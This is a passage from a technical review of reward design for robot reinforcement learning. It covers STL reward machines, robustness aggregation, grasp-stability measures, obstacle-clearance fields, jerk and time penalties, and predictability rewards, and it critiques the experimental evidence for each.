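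A reward machine divides a task into stages and attaches a reward to each move between them. The policy receives the current stage as an extra input, which replaces the history with a record of progress. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger the moves. In a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, the reward-machine agent and an ordinary PPO agent both earned about 0.97 on a 7-by-7 grid. On a 12-by-12 grid, the reward-machine agent averaged 0.98 over five training runs and the PPO agent averaged 0.20. The PPO agent was rewarded only for opening the door, so some of this difference comes from the intermediate goal.

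Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also tested a cart that balances a pole while visiting region A and then region B. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. Some policies stayed near A and collected 2 per step, for a total of around 800. The researchers then wrote an STL formula for being stuck, in which the cart stays on A's side for 300 steps, and ended the episode whenever the formula held. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000.

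In these machines, STL mostly detects events, and barely entering region B earns as much as stopping in the middle of it. A designer could require a minimum STL robustness before the machine moves on, but exceeding that minimum would still earn nothing extra. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues report rewards and episode lengths for these two tasks, not STL robustness, so the results show faster learning but don't show whether margins widened.

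Bozkurt and colleagues build the margin into the machine itself. Their method translates any STL formula into a machine with timers. If the formula says that a robot must return within 1 s of leaving a region, the machine starts a timer when the robot leaves. It stores these timers instead of the whole history. To include margins, it treats every measurement as if it contained random error. In their worked example, the probability that a predicate holds is

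0.5 + margin, limited to between 0 and 1

A robot 0.1 units inside the boundary counts as 60% inside and 40% outside, and the machine divides its weight between the two possibilities. Moving more than 0.5 units inside doesn't increase the inside percentage any further.

The trade-off between margin and success therefore depends on the assumed error. With the formula above, the sure route to the disc scores 0.6, and the risky one scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. If position errors reach half a metre, the risky route is the better choice, because the sure route would often miss the disc. If errors reach only 5 cm, the sure route scores 1 and the risky route 0.9 by the same method. The designer therefore has to choose an error size that matches the conditions of use. That choice is easier to justify than an arbitrary weight on robustness.

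The experiments used a simulated cart-pole and four robot arms or hands. The controlled point had to pass +3 on a line, then −3, and stay between −6 and 6 throughout. A harder version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of passing each mark. Policies trained with the method quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate on the easier version and optimal or near-optimal rates on the harder one. On the harder version, policies trained directly on the STL score did much worse, whether they used stored observations or a recurrent network for memory. The comparison probably favors the method somewhat, because the other policies received the running STL score at every step, and the sum of those scores is not the score of the whole trajectory.

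The most useful comparison is with a version of the machine that has no margins and only checks whether each predicate is true. The two versions had similar satisfaction rates, but the one with margins typically reached higher STL robustness (maximum 1.5). This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding margin changes how a policy succeeds without making it succeed less often. The results cover five training runs per method and appear only as smoothed learning curves, with negative scores set to zero. Bozkurt and colleagues didn't disturb the robots to see whether the higher scores led to fewer failures.

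Another way to remove the history is to plan a route in advance. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first compute a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes shape over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at time *t* is

*k* × (radius of the tube at *t* − distance from its centre at *t*)

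where *k* is a scaling factor. The policy needs only its current state and the time. The reward is highest at the centre, so it favours a wide margin at every step.

The tube is stricter than the formula. If a spacecraft may pass through either of two regions, a tube through one penalizes trajectories through the other, even if they satisfy the formula. Rewards also add up over time, so a long stretch near the centre can make up for a brief exit. Jagabathula and colleagues tested a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, and showed trajectories that satisfy each specification. However, the cart left its tube slightly during one of the intervals when it had to stay in a target region. The researchers describe its recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail outright at the boundary, but acknowledge that such an exit could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting. They give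 no satisfaction rates or STL robustness scores, so it is unclear how often the policies succeed or how their margins compare with those of other methods.

### One moment gets all the credit

The minimum in the STL rules makes the score meaningful, but it also makes learning harder. On the tight path, the score of 0.02 depends only on the reading at 6 s. Moving away from the wall at 4 s or stopping closer to the centre of the goal would not change it. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. It is worst when several requirements tie for the lowest score, because improving any one of them alone does not change the overall score.

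An earlier alternative, the arithmetic-geometric mean, averages the scores. When all *M* scores are positive, it multiplies the values of (1 + score), takes the *M*th root and subtracts 1. Its sign still shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, but its size no longer gives a safe distance. For the final "and" of the wall example, the tight path scores √(1.2 × 1.02) − 1 ≈ 0.106, even though an error of just over 2 cm could break the requirement.

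Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a new rule for "and" that stays closer to the minimum. When all scores are positive, it is a weighted average with

weight = exp(−ν × (score − lowest score) ÷ lowest score)

The parameter ν controls how closely the result follows the minimum, and they set it to 3. The lowest score has a weight of 1, and much higher scores have weights near 0. For the final "and", this weighting gives the wide path a score of about 0.268 and leaves the tight path at 0.02.

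They also prove that any rule with all the properties they wanted must sometimes give a lower combined score when one of its inputs rises. This can happen even for a successful trajectory. If the wall score on the wide path rose from 0.3 to 0.35, the combined score would rise from 0.268 to 0.273. If the wall score rose further to 0.5, the combined score would fall to 0.262. Moving away from the wall would then lower the reward, although it could not make the trajectory more fragile.

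Their experiment used a simulated point robot that had to visit two small circles every 4 s. The robot was fast enough for only one of two candidate patterns of movement. With no guidance, training found the workable pattern in 84% of 25 runs with the ordinary minimum, 60% with the new rule and 48% with the arithmetic-geometric mean. When a controller gave the robot a weak initial push towards the right pattern, the rates were 100% with both the minimum and the new rule, and 28% with the arithmetic-geometric mean. In successful runs, the new rule satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum. A designer who expects training to start near a good solution may gain some speed from the new rule, but the results don't justify abandoning the minimum in general.

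A more common repair is to smooth the minimum:

smooth minimum = −(1/β) × log(sum of exp(−β × score))

A smaller β spreads the credit over more moments but moves the result further from the true minimum. On the tight path, the reading at 6 s gets about 98% of the credit for staying clear of the wall when β is 50. When β is 10, it gets 63% and the reading at 4 s gets 28%, but the smoothed wall score is −0.026, so a successful trajectory would count as a failure.

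Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, use a smoothed score for training and the exact one for evaluation. Their simulator is differentiable, so they can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the score, even on a failed attempt. They train a population of policies together, with a term that pushes the policies to behave differently. The method had the highest average success rate on five of six drone and robot-arm tasks, including returning a ping-pong ball. Policies for two tasks worked on real robots. Like the patrol, these tasks mainly test whether a graded score helps the robot find its first successes.

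### Metres and degrees

The minimum of margins measured in different units has no clear meaning, because changing a unit can change which margin is smallest and therefore what the robot learns to improve. Suppose a cart is 0.3 m inside its target region and its pole is 5° inside its limit. If the designer measures angles in degrees, the scores are 0.3 and 5, and the minimum increases only when the cart moves further inside its region. If the designer uses radians, the scores are 0.3 and 0.087, and the minimum increases only when the pole moves closer to upright.

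Varnai and Dimarogonas include scale-invariance among their desired properties, but they mean only that multiplying every score by the same factor multiplies the result by that factor. This does not put metres and degrees on a common scale. A sensible solution is to divide each margin by the size of the error expected in use. With expected errors of 0.1 m and 1°, the cart's margin is three times its expected error and the pole's is five times, so the cart is the weaker point. Many of the experiments use only positions, which avoids the problem. Bozkurt and colleagues, for example, reduce every robot to one rescaled coordinate.

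For box-shaped tubes, Jagabathula and colleagues leave the scaling to the designer, who chooses a gain for each dimension. The reward is the sum of the scaled margins instead of their minimum, so a large margin in one dimension can offset a violation in another. For example, with gains of 1 and angles in radians, an upright pole in a tube of ±15° contributes 0.26, so the total reward would remain positive with the cart 0.2 m outside its range.

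### Margins in time

The wide path has the larger margin in space, but it reaches the goal at the last possible reading. If the robot started 2 s late and then moved exactly as before, it would be 0.7 m from the goal at 10 s and would fail. The tight path reaches the goal at 8 s, so it would still succeed with the same delay. Temporal robustness is the largest time shift under which a trajectory still satisfies the formula.

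In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a warehouse robot with two such objectives. One maximizes the probability that a trajectory tolerates every delay up to a chosen limit. The other maximizes the expected value of the lowest spatial score under any of those delays. In the storage task, the robot had to reach an area within 14 steps and stay there for two, with a delay limit of two steps. In the loading task, it had to visit two stations every three steps, with a delay limit of one step. The researchers tested each policy on 1,000 simulated trajectories.

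| Task | Trained to maximize | Satisfied the formula | Also tolerated the delays | Mean spatial robustness | Mean temporal robustness (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | probability of tolerating delays | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 | 8.8 |
| Storage | worst-case spatial score | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 | 8.2 |
| Loading | probability of tolerating delays | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 | −3.8 |
| Loading | worst-case spatial score | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 | −3.6 |

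Wang and colleagues consider the differences between the two objectives statistically insignificant, although the spatial objective drew the robot towards the centre of the storage area.

For "eventually" tasks, the per-step reward derived from the spatial objective is exp(β × score), with β = 50, so a score of 0.3 earns about 148 times as much as a score of 0.2. The reward can therefore favour a policy that scores 0.3 once in 100 attempts and fails on the rest over one that scores 0.2 every time. For "always" tasks, the reward is −exp(−β × score), which heavily penalizes violations but is almost zero for scores of both 0.2 and 0.3, so widening an already comfortable margin barely increases the reward.

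The experiments include no policy trained without regard to delays, so they don't show how much either objective improved tolerance to them. Wang and colleagues also calculated temporal robustness by shifting recorded trajectories in time, not by delaying the robot. If the robot were actually delayed, its policy could speed up and meet a deadline that the shifted recording misses.

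## Grasp strength and clearance as reward terms

Two physical quantities measure margin directly: the largest disturbance a grasp can resist before the object slips, and the distance between the arm and an obstacle. A simulator can compute both from quantities it already tracks. The robot doesn't have to measure them in use, because the reward is needed only during training.

### The Ferrari-Canny epsilon

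A finger that presses on an object exerts a normal force, straight into the surface, and a friction force along it. Coulomb's law limits the second:

friction force ≤ μ × normal force

where μ is the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this limit form a cone around the normal, called the friction cone. Its sides lean 45° from the normal when μ is 1, but only 11° when μ is 0.2.

Most contact forces also twist the object about its centre of mass. A wrench is six numbers that describe a force and its torque. *Deep Learning Approaches to Grasp Synthesis* (Newbury, Gu and colleagues, 2022), a review, defines a grasp as in force closure if the forces available at its contacts can compensate for any external wrench.

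Force closure is a yes-or-no property, and the Ferrari-Canny epsilon measures how far a grasp is from losing it. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *FIRMGrasp*, approximate each friction cone by a pyramid and compute the wrench for each of its edges, with one unit of normal force. All weighted averages of these wrenches form the set of wrenches that the grasp can produce with one unit of normal force in total. Epsilon is the radius of the largest ball centred on zero that fits inside this set, so it is the largest disturbance the grasp can resist in its weakest direction, per unit of total normal force.

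Suppose two fingers squeeze a flat disc on a frictionless table from opposite sides. Only three numbers matter here: the force along the line between the fingers, the force across it, and the twist. If the torque is divided by the disc's radius to give it the units of a force,

epsilon = μ ÷ √(μ² + 2)

This gives 0.58 when μ is 1 and 0.14 when μ is 0.2. With a μ of 0.2 and a total normal force of 10 newtons, the grip can resist a push of 2 newtons perpendicular to the line between the fingers, but only 1.4 newtons in its weakest direction, which combines a push with a twist.

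Dividing torque by the radius keeps epsilon from depending on the unit of length, a problem similar to mixing metres and degrees in STL. For a disc with a radius of 3 cm and a μ of 0.5, raw torques in newton-metres give an epsilon of 0.015, and the weakest direction is almost a pure twist. Switching to newton-centimetres raises epsilon to 0.43 and makes the weakest direction mostly a push.

A simulator needs the contact points, surface normals, friction coefficient and centre of mass to compute epsilon. Newbury and colleagues point out that a real robot can rarely observe such properties and has to infer them from partial, noisy data. Epsilon also depends on how contact is modelled. In three dimensions, two point contacts cannot resist a twist about the line joining them, so a two-finger gripper modelled with point contacts always has an epsilon of zero, even though real rubber pads resist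 such twists.

### Training with and without a stability measure

Koenig, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Tactile Sensing in Learning and Deploying Grasp Refinement Algorithms*, put analytic stability measures into the reward for grasp refinement, the task of improving an initial grasp. A term like epsilon would give different rewards to two grasps that both hold the object. It would help less with grasps that don't hold it, because epsilon is zero for every grasp without force closure. Ranking those grasps too requires a signed version that becomes more negative the further a grasp is from force closure. Epsilon also has the same weakness as the minimum in STL, because strengthening a grasp in any direction except its weakest leaves the score unchanged.

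A policy can learn to recognize secure grasps without a reward term for grasp strength. In *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp*, Alexiev, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation with three rewards: one for touching the object with the inner surfaces of the hand, one for raising it, and one for each step that it stays near a goal above the table. The policy moves the fingers and also outputs a score between 0 and 1 that triggers the lift. The hand may drop the object and lose the later rewards if the arm lifts too early, but waiting too long delays those rewards.

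The researchers then trained a second policy to imitate the first, giving it only the finger joints' recent positions and commands. In simulation, it grasped 96% of the objects in YCB, a standard set of household items, and 95% of 3,028 other objects. Its score had an average correlation of 0.77 with epsilon, although neither policy was trained on stability labels.

This weakens the case for an epsilon term when the task already penalizes a loose grip, as when a hand must hold an object in the air for many steps and loses reward if the grip fails. But the correlation only measures how well the score distinguishes strong grasps from weak ones, so an epsilon term might still have made the grasps stronger.

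### How well epsilon predicts a secure grasp

A more basic objection is that a high epsilon often fails to predict a secure grasp. Newbury and colleagues note that force closure is necessary for stability but not sufficient. Force closure means that suitable finger forces exist, but the hand still has to apply them. Epsilon also describes only one exact set of contacts. A grip 1 mm below the rim of a cup can have nearly the same normals, friction and epsilon as a grip 10 mm below it, but a 2 mm upward positioning error would make the higher grip miss the cup.

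Eppner, Mousavian and Fox (2019), in *A Billion Ways to Grasp*, measure this sensitivity by checking what happens to similar grasps:

robustness of a grasp = successful grasps within distance *r* ÷ all grasps within distance *r*

The distance treats a 1 mm shift as equal to a 1° rotation. If 36 of the 40 grasps around the lower grip succeed and 12 of the 40 around the higher one do, their robustness scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The score is the success rate the gripper would have if its positioning errors were spread evenly over the neighbourhood.

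They considered over a billion grasps for each of 21 YCB objects, on a grid with steps of 5 mm and 7.5°, and simulated those that passed a collision test. In each trial, a two-finger gripper closed on the object, shook it back and forth, and rotated it from side to side. The grasp succeeded if the object stayed between the fingers. The grid is too coarse to distinguish a grasp that tolerates an error of 1 mm from one that tolerates 4 mm. The simulation also had no gravity and a fixed friction coefficient of 1, so the score is a poor guide to grasping slippery objects. Using the score as a reward would require a batch of extra simulations for every grasp, whereas adding positioning errors to the training attempts would make an ordinary success reward sensitive to the same errors.

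Enwerem and colleagues deal with uncertain friction instead. Their method takes a probability distribution over plausible friction coefficients, averages the lowest few per cent, and computes epsilon at that average. In one example, the coefficient μ is equally likely to lie between 0.7 and 1.0 or between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest tenth of the distribution runs from 0.10 to 0.14 and averages 0.12.

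For example, if two fingers horizontally squeeze a tapered cup whose sides slope by 10°, the grip needs a μ above 0.18 for force closure. Epsilon is comfortably positive at the overall average μ of about 0.53, but the grip fails at 0.12. More friction never shrinks the set of available wrenches, so a grasp with force closure at 0.12 also has it at every higher value. Enwerem and colleagues use this property to prove that a grasp with a positive score on the worst tenth has force closure with at least 90% probability, provided the assumed friction range is right.

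They scored 1,599 grasps by two robot hands. Of those with force closure at the nominal friction, 53% lost it at the low friction. The new score also predicted the outcomes of simulated tests better than ordinary epsilon did. In a shaking test, the new score ranked a successful grasp above a failed one 63% of the time, while ordinary epsilon did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In a picking test, the new score did so 78% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary epsilon.

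The difference was larger in a lift with a sideways pull at a μ of 0.2. Of the grasps with a positive new score, 70% kept hold of the object, compared with only 25% of those that had a positive ordinary epsilon but failed the new test. In trials with a third hand at the same friction, 95% of grasps with a positive score kept the object, but this figure counts only grasps that made contact. The guarantee covers force closure, but a successful lift also depends on how the fingers move and how hard they press, which may explain the 30% of failures in the first group.

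Both papers use their scores to rank or select grasps, and neither trains a policy with its score as a reward. The papers give good reasons to prefer the new scores to plain epsilon, but a policy trained on either score would also learn grasps that score well only because the simulator's contact model is wrong.

### A reward for keeping clear of obstacles

Clearance is easier to compute than epsilon, since it requires only the distance to the nearest surface. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal beyond two pillars. The policy received the gripper's position and velocity and the goal's location, but no information about the pillars. It could still learn where they usually stood, because their layout was the same in every episode apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm. The pillars had a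 radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

The reward at each step was the sum of eight terms:

| Term | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| Distance | −1 × distance to the goal in metres |
| Success | +5, once, on reaching the goal |
| Progress | +1 × any reduction in that distance |
| Smoothness | −0.03 × (change in the size of the movement command)² |
| Potential field | −1.5 × closeness to the pillars |
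| Height | a penalty that grows as the gripper rises above the pillars |
| Collision | −0.2 for each step inside a pillar |
| Time | −0.05 for each step |

The potential field provides the margin. For each pillar,

closeness = ((80 mm − clearance) ÷ 80 mm)²

It is 1 at the surface and inside the pillar, and 0 at clearances of 80 mm or more. The penalty is therefore 1.5 for a step at the surface and 0.375 for a step 40 mm away, which is more than the collision penalty for a step inside the pillar. Hao intended this term to change the best policy. Despite its name, it differs from potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in a state's score and leaves the best policy unchanged.

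Without the field, the collision penalty is the same for every path that stays outside the pillars, and the time penalty favours the shortest one. The same incentive drew the arm to the narrow route past the vase. Hao compared the full reward with several alternatives, counting an attempt as a safe success if the gripper reached the goal without entering a pillar. The figures are averages over 30 training runs, or 10 for the two larger collision penalties.

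| Reward | Smallest clearance in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Without the field | 8.4 mm | 83.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Without the field and height terms | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Distance, collision and time only | 9.7 mm | 95.3% | 30.2% | 9.7% |
| Without field and height, collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
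| Without field and height, collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |

With the pillars used in training, the full reward had no statistically significant advantage over the version without the field and height terms, but it helped when the pillars were larger. Because the policy did not observe the pillars, it followed the same path whatever their size, and every extra millimetre of radius removed a millimetre of clearance. A clearance of 47.9 mm falls to 22.9 mm after the largest increase, while a clearance of 9.6 mm is gone before the radius reaches 40 mm.

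This is some of the clearest evidence that a margin term can turn fragile successes into robust ones, because the experiment measured both the margin and the failures it prevented. But the failures were partly a product of the simulation. The pillars had no solid body, so the gripper could pass through one with a penalty of 0.2 per step and still collect the success bonus. Hao acknowledges that this accounts for part of the steep decline. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 or 50 produced a useful margin in only a few runs, probably because a path that just misses the pillar still incurs no penalty.

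Lack of information about the pillars doesn't explain the result either. When Hao gave the policy the pillars' positions and clearances, training without the field and height terms still led to collisions in 83.1% of attempts at 55 mm, compared with at most 1.2% under the full reward. Two other learning algorithms showed the same pattern. Hao did not train with pillars of varying size, because the tests were meant to use unfamiliar sizes. Such training would be the obvious alternative to a clearance term for a designer who knows that obstacle sizes vary.

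Keeping this margin made paths 19% longer than without the field, and the policy reached fewer of the most distant goals. A conventional planner that was given the pillars' positions and sizes never collided and kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius, although its paths were more than twice as long. The policy learned a fixed margin, so its clearance shrank as the pillars grew.

### When the penalty is too large

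The buffer's size depends on the field's weight. In a separate test with ten training runs per setting, halving the weight from 1.5 to 0.75 cut the clearance from 46.5 mm to 25.0 mm and safe success at 55 mm from 89.8% to 51.8%. Doubling the original weight to 3 raised the clearance to 67.8 mm and nearly eliminated collisions, but three of the ten policies almost never reached the goal. Safe success fell to 55.6% even with the small pillars from training.

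An experiment by Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, shows a more extreme version of this failure. A simulated arm had to press a button set in a box, with a penalty for touching any other part of the box. The normal reward at each step was

0.001 × closeness to the button + 2.5 × depth of the press − 0.2 × tanh(largest collision force ÷ 20)

The last term levels off at 0.2, however hard the arm hits the box. An arm that stays away from the box earns almost nothing but avoids the penalty. An arm still learning to press the button will often hit the box first.

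The researchers then raised the collision penalty sharply and trained policies with Domino, an existing method that looks for several different ways to solve a task while keeping the reward near the best found. These policies avoided the object altogether, and their final rewards were close to zero. They would have looked safe if judged only by collisions. A similar problem appeared under the normal penalty when the researchers added random noise to the network's parameters to encourage exploration. The arm hit the box so often during exploration that the final policies tended not to touch anything.

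Another result from the same experiment shows that pressing the button was still worthwhile under the larger penalty. Braun and colleagues also tried a two-stage method with that penalty. It first searches over whole smooth movements for ones that earn a high reward, then trains the policies on a mixture of those movements and new experience. All of its policies pressed the button and earned much more than the ones that stayed away. Domino's policies had stopped approaching the box before they learned to press the button.

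A clearance term can cause the same trouble if the task requires the robot to approach the object that the term protects. Hao's task avoids this because every goal lies at least 81 mm from the pillars' usual surfaces, just beyond the 80 mm reach of the field. An arm picking up a cup from between two vases needs a field around the vases but not around the cup, or the reward will penalize the last few centimetres of every successful grasp.

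## Rewards for smoothness, effort and speed

Measuring grasp strength and clearance requires a model of the objects around the robot, but smoothness, path length and time can be measured from a recording of the robot's own movement, so a designer can add them to the reward for almost any task. However, they measure execution quality rather than the reliability margin, so rewarding them makes a policy more reliable only if the measured feature is related to why attempts fail.

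### How to compute jerk

Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is the third derivative of position. If a robot records its position *x* every Δ*t* seconds, then

jerk at step *t* = (*x*ₜ₊₃ − 3*x*ₜ₊₂ + 3*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ) ÷ Δ*t*³

In three dimensions, the program does this for each coordinate and takes the length of the resulting vector. It then averages these lengths over all steps to get one score for the attempt.

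Following the same path at half the speed divides jerk by eight, so a penalty on average jerk partly rewards moving slowly. Calculating jerk from position readings also magnifies measurement errors. At 20 readings per second, a 1 mm error in a single reading creates false jerk of up to 24 m/s³. A simulator provides exact positions, but a real robot would have to filter its readings first.

### A smoothness term for successful attempts

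In the *SmoothVLA* experiments, average jerk rose from 0.374 m/s³ after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations to 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning. It rose in all four groups of LIBERO tasks, from 4% in the group with varied objects to 11% in the group with the longest tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to random exploration combined with a sparse reward. This is plausible, since a pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalize jitter unless it causes a failure.

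Their reward for a whole attempt is

reward = success × (1 − λ × average jerk)

where success is 1 or 0. They set λ to 0.2 after a grid search. A failed attempt earns nothing however smoothly the arm moved, so the arm cannot collect reward by hovering in front of the shelf. A success with a jerk of 0.374 earns 0.925, and one with a jerk of 0.402 earns 0.920. Jerk would have to exceed 5 m/s³ before a success earned less than a failure.

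Training starts from the supervised policy and uses GRPO, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. The difference in reward between a smoother success (0.925) and a rougher one (0.920) has almost no effect in a group that contains a failure. With one failure and seven successes, the smoother successes get an advantage of +0.39 and the rougher ones +0.37. In a group of eight successes, half at each level of jerk, the advantages are +1 and −1. Jerk therefore has little influence while the policy still fails, but it becomes the entire training signal once the policy stops failing, even if the differences in jerk are trivial.

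Li and colleagues report that jerk fell by 4.5% compared with the supervised policy and by 13.8% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. These percentages don't quite match the averages above, because a 4.5% reduction from the supervised policy's 0.374 gives 0.357, which is only 11% below ordinary reinforcement learning's 0.402.

They also measured success under unfamiliar conditions on LIBERO-Plus, an extended version of the benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent for GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts.

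| Test condition | GRPO | GRPO with jerk term | DPO | DPO with jerk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Reworded instructions | 36.7 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Different lighting | 15.4 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Different background | 48.8 | 61.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Different layout | 55.7 | 64.4 | 58.2 | 62.9 |

Li and colleagues say these results cover four groups of tasks, but the GRPO figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for one group, LIBERO-Spatial, so the evidence may be narrower than it seems.

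The gain with unfamiliar backgrounds is large and appears with both training methods. The gain with reworded instructions almost disappears under DPO, which weakens the paper's suggestion that smoother motion helps a policy follow instructions. In a separate test, using random noise in place of the jerk term slightly lowered success, so the benefit doesn't come simply from breaking ties.

It is unclear why less jerk should help a robot cope with a new tablecloth. Perhaps a policy changes direction more often when it misreads a scene, so a jerk penalty would favour attempts in which the policy read the scene correctly. The experiments don't test this explanation. They also don't include pushes to the arm, heavier objects or changes in friction, the disturbances that smooth motion would most plausibly help with.

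### A cost for every step

Amin and colleagues use time instead of smoothness in *π*0.6*. Their reward is

−1 for every step before the end

0 at the last step of a successful attempt

−*C* at the last step of a failed attempt

A successful episode therefore has a return of minus the number of steps it took. The constant *C* has to be large, because without it a robot that dropped the portafilter after ten seconds would have a higher return than one that served the espresso after three minutes.

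The size of *C* also sets how much reliability the reward will trade for speed. If successes and failures take equally long on average,

expected return = −(average number of steps) − (failure rate × *C*)

Suppose *C* is 10,000, the number of commands the robot sends in 200 seconds. One more percentage point of failures then lowers the average reward as much as 100 extra steps, or 2 seconds. A policy that was 5 seconds faster but failed 2 percentage points more often would therefore earn a higher average reward. With a *C* of 100,000, it would have to be more than 40 seconds faster to do so.

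Amin and colleagues train a value network to predict the number of steps left until success. The advantage of the actions over the next *N* steps is

(predicted steps left before) − (predicted steps left after) − *N*

The advantage is positive only if the robot gets closer to finishing the task faster than predicted. The method converts the advantage into a label, "positive" or "negative", and labels every human correction "positive". It then trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, with their labels as an extra input. When the policy is used, this input is always "positive".

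When the cup slips, the predicted time to success rises, so this reward does distinguish the late catch from the steady placement. But it doesn't penalize a near miss with the vase, because the near miss takes no extra time.

Speed improves reliability when there is a deadline. In the box-assembly task, which has a limit of 600 seconds, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a simpler laundry task, the first round of training raised success above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. These are strong results for real robots, but the training also added hundreds of new attempts and, for some tasks, human corrections. The main experiments didn't test training without the time penalty, so they don't show how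 much of the improvement it caused.

Speed can also reduce reliability. Moving along the same path twice as fast quadruples the acceleration, so the gripper has to hold the cup against four times the inertial force. The robot also has half as long to react if the cup begins to slip. If *C* is large enough, the reward will discourage speeds that cause failures in training, but it still favours any speed-up that reduces the margin for error without causing such failures.

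### Rewarding predictable motion

Jerk depends on only four consecutive positions. Other methods reward regularity over a whole movement, such as a steady walking gait, on the theory that a policy with fewer unnecessary variations will react less to noise.

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, penalize entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Their policy maximizes

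expected total reward − α × entropy of the actions, given the states

This entropy is hard to compute, so they train a second network to predict each action from the previous action and from encoded versions of the states before and after it. The reward at each step becomes

original reward + α × log(probability the network gave to the action)

Erratic actions lower the reward because they are hard to predict. The tests covered six simulated locomotion tasks, including a humanoid walking and a cheetah running, with 20 training runs per task. They compared the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), the same algorithm without the new term; LZ-SAC, which rewards compressible action sequences; and Robust Predictable Control (RPC), which limits how much information the policy takes from the states.

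When they added strong random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.30, their method had an average normalized reward of 0.89, against 0.37 for LZ-SAC and 0.56 for RPC. A score of 1 is the best undisturbed result on each task. Most of this gap has nothing to do with noise, because the undisturbed scores were already about 1.00, 0.54 and 0.62. The percentage of its own undisturbed reward that each method kept is a better measure of robustness:

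| Disturbance | Trajectory entropy | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.30 | 90.1% | 90.7% | 68.4% | 89.1% |
| Observation noise of 0.10 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Body mass halved | 75.5% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Body mass increased by half | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 73.2% |

Compared with plain SAC, the entropy term preserved about one percentage point more performance under the strongest noise and six or seven points more when the robot's mass changed. RPC did slightly better under the strongest noise. Percentages are also not very informative for policies that barely worked to begin with, such as LZ-SAC on the humanoid walking task, where it scored 1 and the new method scored 479.

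You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, reward regularity in both states and actions. Total correlation is the amount of information saved by encoding a whole trajectory together instead of encoding each state and action separately. A repetitive gait has a high total correlation because each cycle predicts the next. Since the exact quantity is intractable, they add to the reward at each step

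α × log[(*q*(next state) × *q*(action)) ÷ (*f*(next state) × π(action))]

Here *q* is the probability that a prediction network gives based on the history, *f* is the probability from the network that encodes the states, and π is the policy's probability. The bonus is high when what happens next is predictable from the history.

Across eight simulated control tasks, this method had the highest average reward under observation noise and action noise, but it led under changes in body mass only when the changes were small. These averages have the same weakness as the 0.89 above, because the method also scored higher than most others when there was no disturbance.

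Walker Stand, a task in which a two-legged robot has to stay upright, avoids this problem. Total-correlation training and SAC scored nearly the same there without disturbances (983 and 985), but the total-correlation policy still did better under observation noise, action noise and large changes in mass. Raising the required total correlation made the motion more compressible and the policy more robust without reducing undisturbed reward. This is the best evidence here that regularity itself improves robustness, though it comes from a single simple task.

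Neither paper shows that regular motion makes contact-rich manipulation more robust. Walking is naturally cyclical, but fitting a peg into a hole may require small, irregular corrections whenever the peg catches on the rim. The total-correlation method earned more reward than competing methods on eight tasks from Metaworld, a simulated manipulation benchmark, but You and colleagues tested those policies without disturbances. They describe their objective as a bias towards open-loop behaviour, meaning motion that doesn't depend on sensor readings. A robot that moved entirely this way would be unable to react to a slipping cup and catch it.

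Both objectives still allow the policy to react, and a policy that always responds to a slip in the same way remains fairly predictable. The risk is greater for recoveries that occur too rarely for the prediction network to learn to predict them well.

### Labelling successes by quality

A policy can also learn about quality without any quality reward. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) start with successful demonstrations and score each one by a fixed rule, such as the number of steps it took. They sort the scores into four equal groups, labelled 0 to 3, and train the policy to imitate every demonstration with its label as an extra input. When the policy is used, the operator requests label 3.

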